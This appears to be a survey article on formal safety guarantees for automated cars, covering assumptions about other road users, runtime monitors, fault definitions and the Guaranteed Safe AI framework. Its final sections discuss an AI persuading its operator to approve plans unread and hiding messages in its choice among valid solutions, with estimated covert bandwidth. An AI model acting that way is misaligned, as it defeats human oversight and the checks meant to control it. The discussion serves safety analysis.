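Crisafulli and colleagues' proof does not cover that response once others have broken the rules. It excludes gaps smaller than its invariant allows, because they cannot arise when every car complies. For mixed traffic, the researchers therefore propose tests in which the gap suddenly falls below that minimum, for example because the front car crashes, to check that the automated car still brakes as required.

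## Setting and monitoring the assumptions about other agents

A proof that treats the front car's braking limit as a symbol is valid for every value, so it does not help engineers choose one. They have to take the value from a standard, a regulation or measurements of traffic. Some driver will eventually brake harder than the chosen limit, so the vehicle behind needs a way to detect this and a plan for responding.

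### What IEEE 2846 requires

The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on assumptions about other road users, in April 2022. In an overview, IEEE (2022) asks whether human drivers prepare for the hardest braking the car ahead could theoretically manage, or for the braking they expect from experience. The standard requires developers to consider behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

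For each of several common driving situations, the standard lists quantities that developers must limit. Examples include:

| Situation | Quantities to limit |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | The hardest braking of the road user ahead |
| Driving with someone behind | The follower's acceleration, weakest braking and response time |
| A pedestrian crossing the road | The pedestrian's speed, rate of turning and response time |
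| A junction with priority rules | Other road users' hardest and weakest braking, rate of turning and response time |

In the junction situation another driver may run a red light, so developers cannot simply assume that everyone obeys signals.

The standard states each limit as a symbol and leaves the value to the developer, so two developers could both follow it while one assumes a braking limit of 6 m/s² and the other 10 m/s². It sets no criteria for passing or failing a situation. IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

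The standard is still active. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), amendment 2846a adds situations and road users. IEEE was then selling the approved draft and planned to publish the final text that summer, though its page for the standard still lists a draft. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on how to find values, update them as a situation develops and validate them. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators occasionally attend as observers.

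### Braking limits in regulation

In January 2022, IEEE cited two figures as the only such assumptions in regulation. German rules for automated vehicles allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

Only the German figure limits what another vehicle does. The UN figure concerns the ego vehicle's own braking, and IEEE infers from it what regulators consider foreseeable. The German figure also provides a maximum rate, which the country's general road traffic regulation does not specify. A developer who assumes 8 m/s² is making a less cautious assumption than the German rules for automated vehicles do.

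### Braking limits from recorded traffic

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) derives values for the standard's symbols from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings last almost three hours and contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, identified the situations defined in the standard and took the most extreme value of each quantity as the limit. In 328 cases where a car followed another vehicle, the front vehicle never braked harder than 2.01 m/s².

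The choice of limit makes a large difference to the required gap. Suppose, as before, that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle may accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second before braking at 4 m/s²:

| Origin of the limit | Front car's hardest braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum in the Aachen recordings | 2.01 m/s² | 6 m |
| Example value quoted by Hasuo | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
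| German rules for automated vehicles | 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |

The RSS formula would give a gap of zero for the Aachen limit, but it doesn't apply there. Its proof requires the front car's braking limit to be at least as high as the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking rate, and the limit of 2.01 m/s² is below the guaranteed rate of 4 m/s². The 6-metre gap comes from following both cars' motion until the distance between them stops shrinking. If the front car braked at 8 m/s² with that gap, the ego vehicle could hit it after little more than a second, while travelling about 10 m/s faster than it was.

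The recordings probably contain no emergency braking. If a new case is exchangeable with the 328 recorded ones, there is a 1 in 329 chance that it exceeds their maximum. A car that follows 50 vehicles a day would then encounter a breach about once a week, even on the same campus.

Measurement errors can also make a recorded maximum too high. Certad and colleagues report an acceleration of 6.45 m/s² among 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing the road. This is more than twice the estimate for Usain Bolt that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention, so it seems more likely to be a tracking error than a pedestrian's true acceleration.

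Developers need to know the weakest braking to expect from a driver behind the ego vehicle. The smallest value in the recordings, 0.0001 m/s², comes from a driver who was hardly slowing down in ordinary traffic, so it does not indicate how hard that driver would brake to avoid a crash.

Whether an assumed deceleration is cautious can depend on whether the other driver is in front or behind. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) cites 2.0145 m/s² as a reasonably foreseeable deceleration when discussing how to simulate human drivers behind a braking vehicle, and notes that some drivers will not brake fully, or at all, in an emergency. A low figure is therefore cautious for the driver behind, but for the car in front it leads to the 6-metre gap.

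Engineers can also choose values that produce a distance people already accept. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) assumes that the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² and the rear car responds within 0.6 seconds. It then sets the rear car's guaranteed braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the rule gives 50 metres and the formula gives 48, but this match is not evidence about how hard cars brake.

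### How often road users break the rules

Drivers often leave less than the safe distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that German drivers were too close about 8 per cent of the time. In German and Chinese recordings, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14,317,443 data points from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings. Just over half of the drivers complied strictly with the safe-distance rule, and almost 80 per cent scored at least 0.75 on a scale where 1 means full compliance. The paper notes that the dataset contains perception errors.

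These rates depend on the formula for the safe distance. The 2020 study found many more breaches than an earlier one because it included a one-second reaction time. The rates also don't measure how often drivers exceed a braking limit. The lane-change figure is more relevant because Jeon and Mitra's motorway proof requires anyone who cuts in to leave a safe gap. If the figure held for their definition of a safe gap, about a quarter of lane changes would fall outside the proof.

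Priority at junctions is equally uncertain. *FLUID* (2025), a dataset of traffic at junctions with signals, includes 922 encounters at one junction between a vehicle turning left and one going straight on while the light was green. The turning vehicle gave way in 502, the other vehicle gave way in 415, and neither clearly did in five. If turning drivers are supposed to give way, as is usual where people drive on the right, the vehicle with priority yielded in 45 per cent of the encounters. Some of those drivers may have yielded out of courtesy, so this is not a violation rate. But a model in which turning drivers always give way would leave out those encounters.

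Violation rates also vary by place and time. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings from several cities, shows large differences between junctions in red-light running, wrong-way driving and crossing solid lines. It concludes that an automated vehicle in mixed city traffic cannot assume that others follow the rules. *FLUID* compared 110, 26 and 68 signal cycles at three junctions and found that violation rates varied from cycle to cycle and that they may be higher in lighter traffic.

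Some apparent violations are errors in the data. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) used vehicles' movements to correct the recorded state of traffic lights, which lowered the estimated rate of red-light running. The estimate also depended on how strictly the researchers defined a violation.

### Learning a limit from counterexamples

Instead of starting with the data, engineers can start with a controller and work out what it needs other drivers to do. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, give the example of two cars approaching a junction at right angles, each at distance d from it. The ego vehicle travels at a constant speed v, and the junction is w metres wide. The ego vehicle has left the junction after (d + w)/v seconds, so there is no collision if the other car's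 speed u satisfies

d/u > (d + w)/v

The paper prints this inequality with the two speeds swapped. If d is 40 metres, w is 10 metres and v is 10 m/s, the ego vehicle is clear after five seconds and the other car must stay below 8 m/s. The engineers can then check this bound against recorded traffic, without modelling anything else about the other driver.

For harder cases, Chen and colleagues find the limit automatically:

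1. They fix the ego controller and the property it must satisfy. At first, only physics limits the other agent.
2. A program called S-TaLiRo searches for behaviour by the other agent that makes the controller fail.
3. They take selected moments from the failed runs as negative examples, and moments from recorded driving as positive examples.
4. A classifier draws a boundary that keeps every positive example inside and as many negative examples as possible outside. The boundary can vary with the situation, so a driver may have a lower acceleration limit when the cars are close together.
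5. The search begins again with the other agent confined to this boundary. The process ends when the search finds no failure or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The learned limit is a dynamics encoding because the search covers only behaviour within that limit. But step 4 prevents the method from excluding recorded behaviour to make a bad controller pass.

Chen and colleagues tested an automated car that moves into a lane ahead of a human driver. They used recordings from a US database of more than 50 million miles of driving. When only physical limits constrained the human driver, the search found that the driver could accelerate and block the lane change. After four rounds it found no more failures. The researchers then removed the collision-avoidance constraint from the controller, and the search produced a crash.

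They also prove a statistical guarantee for the boundary. In its simplest version, suppose there are N independent positive examples and the classifier uses p features. The probability that more than a fraction ε of new examples fall outside the boundary is at most

Σ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to p + 2

With 10 features, 2,000 examples and ε = 1 per cent, this is about 4 per cent.

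The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because successive moments from one drive are not independent, and drivers may react differently to the new controller than they did in the recordings. The 1 per cent also applies to individual moments rather than whole manoeuvres. A five-second lane change sampled ten times a second contains 50 moments, so up to half of all lane changes could include a breach. S-TaLiRo tests only a sample of behaviours, so it can miss a crash that the boundary permits.

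The method also tends to exclude behaviour that is dangerous for the controller and absent from the recordings, which may include emergency manoeuvres.

### From a proved model to a runtime monitor

Because any of these limits may be wrong, the vehicle needs to check them as it drives. ModelPlex, part of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the check from the verified model itself. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, explain it for a car approaching a fixed obstacle, and Strauss and Mitsch use it for two cars in one lane. With a braking limit of 6 m/s², the two-car version works as follows:

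1. The engineers prove that every run of the model α is safe if it starts in a permitted state.
2. They write down the question that the monitor must answer, which is whether the model can get from an observed state x to the next observed state x⁺. In the logic, this is ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺).
3. The theorem prover turns the question into ordinary arithmetic before the vehicle is in use. For a front car at position y with speed w, the result includes conditions such as w⁺ = w + at, y⁺ = y + wt + ½at² and a ≥ −6, where t is the time between observations and a is the car's acceleration.
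4. During the drive, the software puts the measurements into these conditions. If they hold, the model contains the observed transition and the proof covers the new state.
5. If a condition fails, the software raises an alarm and switches to a fallback, such as emergency braking.

Suppose the front car slows from 20 to 19.2 m/s in a tenth of a second. Its acceleration is −8 m/s², so the check fails. A final speed of 19.4 m/s or more would have met the braking condition.

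Fulton and Platzer distinguish a *controller monitor*, which checks the ego vehicle's commands, from a *model monitor*, which also checks the resulting motion. The software can replace a faulty command before it takes effect, but it can detect hard braking by the front car only after the braking has begun.

Sensor errors make detection slower. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the acceleration calculated over a tenth of a second may be wrong by 2 m/s². A front car that brakes at a permitted 5 m/s² could then appear to brake at 7 m/s². Measuring over a second reduces the error to 0.2 m/s² but delays the alarm.

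### When the alarm comes too late

In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) monitor an assumption about the maximum speed of an oncoming obstacle in a robot's lane. The robot brakes when the distance between them falls to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover at the assumed maximum speed while the robot brakes, and a buffer. In their example, the assumed maximum is 0.2 and the obstacle reaches 0.25. The monitor detects this and triggers a switch to a state from which the robot can stop without a collision.

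Such a state may no longer exist. Aniculaesei and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed speed is too low, the robot brakes too late to avoid a collision. The alarm gives the robot time to stop if the obstacle exceeds the limit while it is still far away, but it doesn't help if the obstacle speeds up after the robot has started braking, because the robot can do nothing more. For example, if the robot needs four seconds to stop and the obstacle covers a distance of 1.0 in that time instead of the expected 0.8, only a buffer of more than 0.2 prevents a collision.

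The same can happen on a motorway. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and keeps a gap of 48 metres, which matches the German rule of thumb. The car in front hits an obstacle and stops instantly. The ego vehicle needs 48 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so it would have to start braking immediately. If it responds after 0.6 seconds, it hits the car in front at about 16 m/s (59 km/h). The monitor would detect the breach correctly, but no available action would prevent the crash.

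Fulton and Platzer point out that the safety guarantee is lost when reality departs from the model, unless the deviations are bounded. Engineers could, for example, prove that comfortable braking is enough if the front car brakes at up to 6 m/s², and that emergency braking is enough up to 10 m/s². The monitor would signal when to switch between them, and the proof would have to include the time this takes. Neither result would cover a front car that stops instantly.

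### What the vehicle does after a breach

If the braking limit is in the dynamics, engineers have to design the fallback separately from the proof.

One approach is Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer describe for controllers that learn by trial and error. While the model monitor finds no discrepancy, the controller may choose only commands that the controller monitor permits. When it finds one, the controller may choose any command, because the list of safe commands depended on a model that no longer fits. A refined version rewards the controller for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the observations. In experiments, this quickly brought the system back to states known to be safe. But an unrestricted controller could accelerate behind a hard-braking car, so a fixed emergency-braking response seems better in that case.

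Fulton and Platzer also describe a method that keeps several verified models and permits only commands that are safe under every model that observations have not ruled out. This works best when the models make conflicting predictions. Gentle braking, for example, is consistent with braking limits of 6, 8 and 10 m/s², so the vehicle would have to keep the gap required for 10 m/s² from the start. If a car braked at 7 m/s², that would rule out the lowest limit but leave the required gap unchanged.

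The proof can apply again after a breach. If the front car briefly brakes too hard while the ego vehicle is far behind, the invariant may still hold afterwards. If it does, and the front car goes back to braking within its limit, the theorem applies from that state. After an alarm, the software should therefore check both that the invariant still holds and that the latest motion fits the model.

If the limit is a rule, the software can record that the front car broke it and continue with the prescribed response. In RSS, that response depends on the gap, not on whether the front car exceeded its limit. A false alarm therefore adds a wrong entry to the record but does not cause unnecessary emergency braking, which could endanger the car behind. If the software misses a breach, the ego vehicle still brakes in response to the gap.

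However, the prescribed braking may be too weak, as in the earlier example, where a 48.2-metre gap was too short for a car braking at 4 m/s². Engineers could trigger harder braking based on the remaining gap or on a monitor like the one for a dynamics encoding.

Sensor errors also affect the record. If measured acceleration may be wrong by 2 m/s² and the limit is 8, a reading of 9 could come from a driver who braked at a permitted 7.

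## Not colliding and not being at fault as safety claims

When the ego vehicle's software records that another driver broke a rule, its maker has evidence about who was at fault. But people who hear that a car is "provably safe" may expect that it will not crash. The difference between not being at fault and not crashing caused a dispute in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety.

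### Having accidents and causing them

David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, answered critics who think formal proof is of little use for systems that operate among people in the physical world. He proposed building a provably safe car in layers. A verified operating-system kernel would rule out certain software faults, and conventional reliability analysis would bound the failure rate of the sensors. Simple verified code would block any command from the car's neural network that broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). He did not claim that this would solve AI safety in general.

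Manheim argued that safety among many agents means an agent's own behaviour does not cause harm. People call someone a safe driver even though another car could hit them. But his original post also claimed that cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect", provided that other cars obey the law or all cars follow RSS.

Oliver Habryka objected that this was plainly false, because a road may be slippery or the software may misread its layout even if every sensor works. He also wrote that RSS does not mention pedestrians. After Manheim referred him to the RSS paper, Habryka accepted that it covers them, but said it does so only by assuming that they follow RSS too. He considered the paper's proofs valid for an extremely simplified toy world. He saw the question of whether they carry over to real roads as the central issue in any argument for provably safe AI.

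Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts and events such as meteor strikes. He maintained that his argument had always been about causing accidents. He replied that if a system were safe only when no damage could occur in any situation involving it, the only safe AI would be a "universal dictator" that controlled every outcome.

Habryka was right about the original sentence. The corrected one still leaves out the road surface, since a car with working sensors can hit a law-abiding driver on ice. Manheim assigns such cases to conventional engineering analysis. His reply about the dictator is a good objection to a demand for absolute safety, but a car could satisfy weaker claims about collisions without controlling everyone, for example that it seldom crashes or that it avoids every crash a good driver would avoid.

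Another commenter argued that the verified code for blocking bad commands would either block so much that the car drove badly or let through commands that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that, apart from lane changes, following the rules mostly means restricting speed, which is easy to check. Strauss and Mitsch have proved that a check of this kind works for two cars in one lane, but nobody in the exchange cited a comparable proof for a city street.

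### Safety "modulo assumptions"

Tom Dietterich argued in the same discussion that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a system to know exactly how much it doesn't know. His examples included toddlers, dogs, kangaroos and people using new kinds of personal transport. He suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", stating the assumptions explicitly and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink them. Manheim agreed with the general point and added the phrase to his title, but he thought the point did not affect his narrower claim about causing accidents.

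The measure can rank two proofs when one allows every behaviour the other allows, and more. For example, a proof that allows the front car to brake at up to 10 m/s² assumes less than one that allows only up to 8 m/s². But the measure can't rank a limit on pedestrians' speed against an assumption that they obey traffic lights. The proofs must also establish the same guarantee. Otherwise the RSS no-blame theorem would rank first because it assumes nothing about other drivers.

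### Reckless driving that breaks no rule

Habryka also suspected that a car could follow RSS and still drive extremely recklessly near pedestrians if the assumptions about them were wrong, though he acknowledged he had not studied the formalism in detail. Manheim replied by quoting the RSS rules for residential streets, which require vehicles to yield and be able to stay 50 centimetres away from a pedestrian.

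On a road with a pavement, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets drivers assume that people on the pavement will not suddenly run out. Suppose a car passes a school at 50 km/h and a child runs into the road 10 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car hits the child at about 43 km/h. At 30 km/h it would have stopped with 1.5 metres to spare. If the engineers assumed that children stay on the pavement, the car is not at fault at either speed.

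Another commenter noted that the RSS website tells drivers to take extra care near a school drop-off zone because children are unpredictable. Engineers who followed this advice would assume that a child might run out, and driving at 50 km/h would then break the rules. Habryka's objection therefore applies to only some choices of assumptions. The no-fault theorem is true for all of them, so engineers cannot use it to choose between them.

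### Who benefits from a no-fault theorem

The theorem gives pedestrians and passengers no limit on how often the car crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of human-driven cars has 100 crashes a year and causes half of them. Automated cars replace the fleet and never cause a crash, but they brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them twice as often. The fleet still has 100 crashes a year, all of them someone else's fault. An injured person may learn from the theorem who should pay compensation, if the courts use the same definition of fault.

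A regulator gains a standard of conduct that it can check recorded drives against. The regulator still needs the crash figures and has to decide whether the standard's assumptions are acceptable.

The manufacturer benefits most from a claim of not being at fault, because its engineers can prove compliance without controlling anyone else. One commenter saw a possible conflict of interest here and quoted a document from the RSS website, which proposes a "safety seal" that would make cars safer and protect carmakers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability assignment". A manufacturer that chooses the assumptions can make more crashes count as other people's fault. Having regulators set the assumed values would reduce this conflict if the regulators had their own evidence.

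### Defining fault without assuming the answer

The same commenter doubted that anyone could define fault with a formula. If a saboteur pours oil on the road and a car skids, the saboteur is to blame. But the oil might have spilled from an overturned lorry, or the road might be icy because the city failed to salt it. In each case somebody could have prevented the crash, and often the car could have too. Even if someone has hidden a stop sign, a careful driver might notice that the junction looks dangerous.

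RSS avoids a search for the causes of a crash by listing each driver's duties in advance. A car that meets these duties is blameless by definition, so evidence for the definition has to come from elsewhere. One source is the theorem that no collisions occur if every car complies. People's judgements could be another. Researchers could show people reconstructed crashes without revealing how RSS assigns blame. Each case in which most of them blamed a car that is blameless under RSS would count against the definition.

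Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, define responsibility without traffic rules, as how much an agent's choices raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with the best it could have done. In their example, a westbound and a northbound car approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. The westbound car fails to stop with probability 0.2 if it brakes, and the northbound car with probability 0.6.

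| Cars that drive on without braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Westbound only | 0.6 |
| Northbound only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

If both cars drive on, Mu and Najib divide the responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a game-theory method that averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could act. If the westbound car is the first to give up braking, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If it is the second, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. Its responsibility is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives the northbound car 0.24. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

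The westbound car bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. If its brakes worked perfectly, its share would rise to 0.8. This is reasonable if the only choice was whether to brake, but it seems unfair if the northbound driver had set out on worn tyres. The model leaves out that decision because it begins at the junction. It also has no rule of priority, so the westbound car's share would be 0.64 even if it had right of way. The modeller still influences the verdict, this time by deciding which actions to include.

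The scores also measure added risk, not blame for a particular crash. If the westbound car brakes and the northbound car drives on, the probability of a crash is 0.2. The northbound car's responsibility is 0.08, because it raised that probability from an unavoidable 0.12. After a crash, most people would probably blame it much more.

Mu and Najib also report that the cars would brake with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625 if being responsible for a crash reduced each car's reward. These figures are unreliable because the formula behind them assigns zero probability to a crash when neither car brakes, which contradicts the table above.

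### Responsibility learned from drivers

Another approach is to observe how drivers share the work of avoiding one another. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wants to do in order to keep everyone safe. Leaving out some smaller terms, their model chooses the agents' actions uᵢ to minimise

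Σ γᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ*)²

while keeping every pair of agents safely apart. Here uᵢ* is the action that agent i would prefer. A large γᵢ makes it costly for that agent to give way, so the agent bears less responsibility. For example, suppose two cars need to brake by a total of 3 m/s² to stay apart, and their values of γ are 0.8 and 0.2. The car with the higher value then brakes at 0.6 m/s² and the other at 2.4 m/s².

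Remy and colleagues trained a neural network to infer these responsibility values from five minutes of drone recordings at one junction. No recording contains the true responsibilities, so they tested how well the inferred values predicted the next second of movement. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.22 metres, depending on the version of the method. It was 0.41 metres under the assumption that all drivers did what they preferred, and 0.14 metres when a network predicted the actions directly.

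Accurate prediction was weak evidence that a network had learned about responsibility. The two versions with the lowest average errors gave every car the same share of responsibility in every scene, which was possible because most of the recorded cars were travelling at a constant speed. A different version gave more plausible results. In one scene, it came to assign more responsibility to a car that had reached the junction after another car.

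Even a perfect version of the method would describe who gives way, which may differ from who should. If cyclists usually brake when cars cut across them, the method will assign most of the responsibility to cyclists, and an automated car that adopted this allocation would cut across them too.

### Collisions that the tested car could have avoided

A car can hit something it had time to avoid and still not be at fault. Manheim hopes that an automated car would move out of the way of someone driving towards it at high speed. The fifth RSS rule, on avoiding accidents, includes such a duty, but Manheim calls it the most challenging rule and says the guarantee of not being at fault does not generally need it. Without that rule, the guarantee leaves out the duty that protects people from a third party's mistake.

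The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping provides a standard for these cases: the "careful and competent" driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to search for a car's failures in simulation. A collision counts against the tested car if such a driver would have avoided it in the same situation, whoever created the danger.

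Their program, CARS, chooses a nearby vehicle as the adversary and drives it into conflict with the tested car. At every step it recalculates which vehicle poses the greatest threat, and it switched adversaries in 12 to 16 per cent of runs. Training steers the program towards collisions that the reference driver would avoid, because one that simply rammed the tested car would reveal little about that car. The researchers then compared the collisions with three models of a reference driver:

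| Reference driver | Collisions it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model, from the UN regulation | 88.7% |
| Japanese model of a careful and competent driver | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

The verdict on the remaining 24 per cent of collisions depends on which model the tester chooses, so "a careful driver would have avoided it" must be defined as precisely as "the other driver was at fault".

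The percentages describe collisions that the program searched for, so they do not estimate how often the tested car crashes or how many real crashes are avoidable. Xiao and colleagues also applied CARS to traffic it had not been trained on. Under the UN regulation's model, 76.4 per cent of the collisions were avoidable on Chinese motorways but only 57.5 per cent at German roundabouts. They point out that a reference driver who only brakes has fewer ways to avoid a collision at a roundabout. Some of the crashes counted as unavoidable there might be avoidable by steering.

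CARS and RSS can give opposite verdicts on the same crash without contradicting each other. An adversary that cuts in dangerously breaks the RSS rules, but the tested car may still have responded worse than a careful driver would have. In principle, engineers could try to prove that the tested car avoids a collision in every situation where the reference driver would. They would first have to define what counts as the same situation for both drivers, because the adversary might have moved differently in response to a different driver.

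### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) extends this kind of reasoning from vehicles to AI systems in general. In its framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

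Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing human behaviour in the world model as a set of possibilities, as in the nondeterministic models of other drivers, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and interpretable. They note that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

Expectations about conduct can also go into the specification. For an automated car, the researchers propose a "rulebook" of ranked rules, which might cover lawful driving and physical harm. They also suggest requiring that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly harm a person. That rule needs formal definitions of harm and causation, so anyone writing the specification would face the dispute between Manheim and Habryka again.

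The car also has a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. If a runtime monitor detects that the main world model no longer fits, the backup takes over. The car can therefore keep some guarantee after another driver does something unexpected, as long as the weaker assumptions still hold.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They also note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.1 per cent per step, this lower bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.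 They add that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, which would make earlier safety tests less relevant.

### People who can be persuaded

A car endangers other people mainly through its movements, so a model of movement covers most of the ways it can injure them. An AI system that gives advice can harm people by changing their decisions, and traffic rules do not cover the ways this can happen.

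Suppose a system gives financial advice, and its specification requires that no client go bankrupt. If the world model assumes that clients always act prudently, the proof may succeed, but it doesn't cover clients whom the system talks into reckless investments. If the model allows clients to do anything, some will go bankrupt whatever the system does, so no system could meet the specification.

The engineers might instead require that the system not *cause* a bankruptcy. The verifier then has to compare what clients do with the advice to what they would have done without it. A model in which clients may do anything allows the same behaviour in both cases, so it cannot distinguish harmful advice from harmless advice. To distinguish them, the engineers would have to model how advice changes decisions, which requires the detailed model of people they had hoped to avoid by letting clients do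 anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifying harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. They consider forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may hold for predicting how people respond to persuasion, but the accurate model could be a neural network that nobody can inspect, and verification requires a model that people have reason to trust.

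Engineers could avoid having to model people's decisions by listing forbidden acts, such as lying and making threats, and proving that the system never commits them. But the system could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. Manheim accepts that not causing harm is too weak a standard for some systems. His example is an AI that explains how to make a biological weapon, and so only enables someone else to do harm. He suggests a rule based on the laws against helping to commit an attack, which would also require the system to refuse whenever it is unsure.

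A system can also persuade the people in charge to break a rule that binds them. Manheim mentions systems with a formal guarantee that a specific process approves all their plans. Suppose a human operator has to read each plan before approving it, and the system persuades the operator to approve plans unread. The operator has then broken the rule, and under a no-fault theorem the system could count as not at fault for any harm that follows. The robot that blocks another robot's target corner also defeats its specification by making another agent violate an assumption.

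One partial safeguard is to limit what the system can communicate. In the discussion of Manheim's post, Dalrymple considers a system that hides messages in its choice among equally valid solutions. A choice among four solutions can carry two bits, so the choice carries no information if the specification permits only one. He suggests that two bits a day might be acceptable. Another commenter expected such a low limit to require too much computation to be practical, and thought that a leak of about one bit per sentence was more realistic. Either limit applies only to hidden messages. Even if the specification permits only one solution, that solution could be a persuasive piece of writing.
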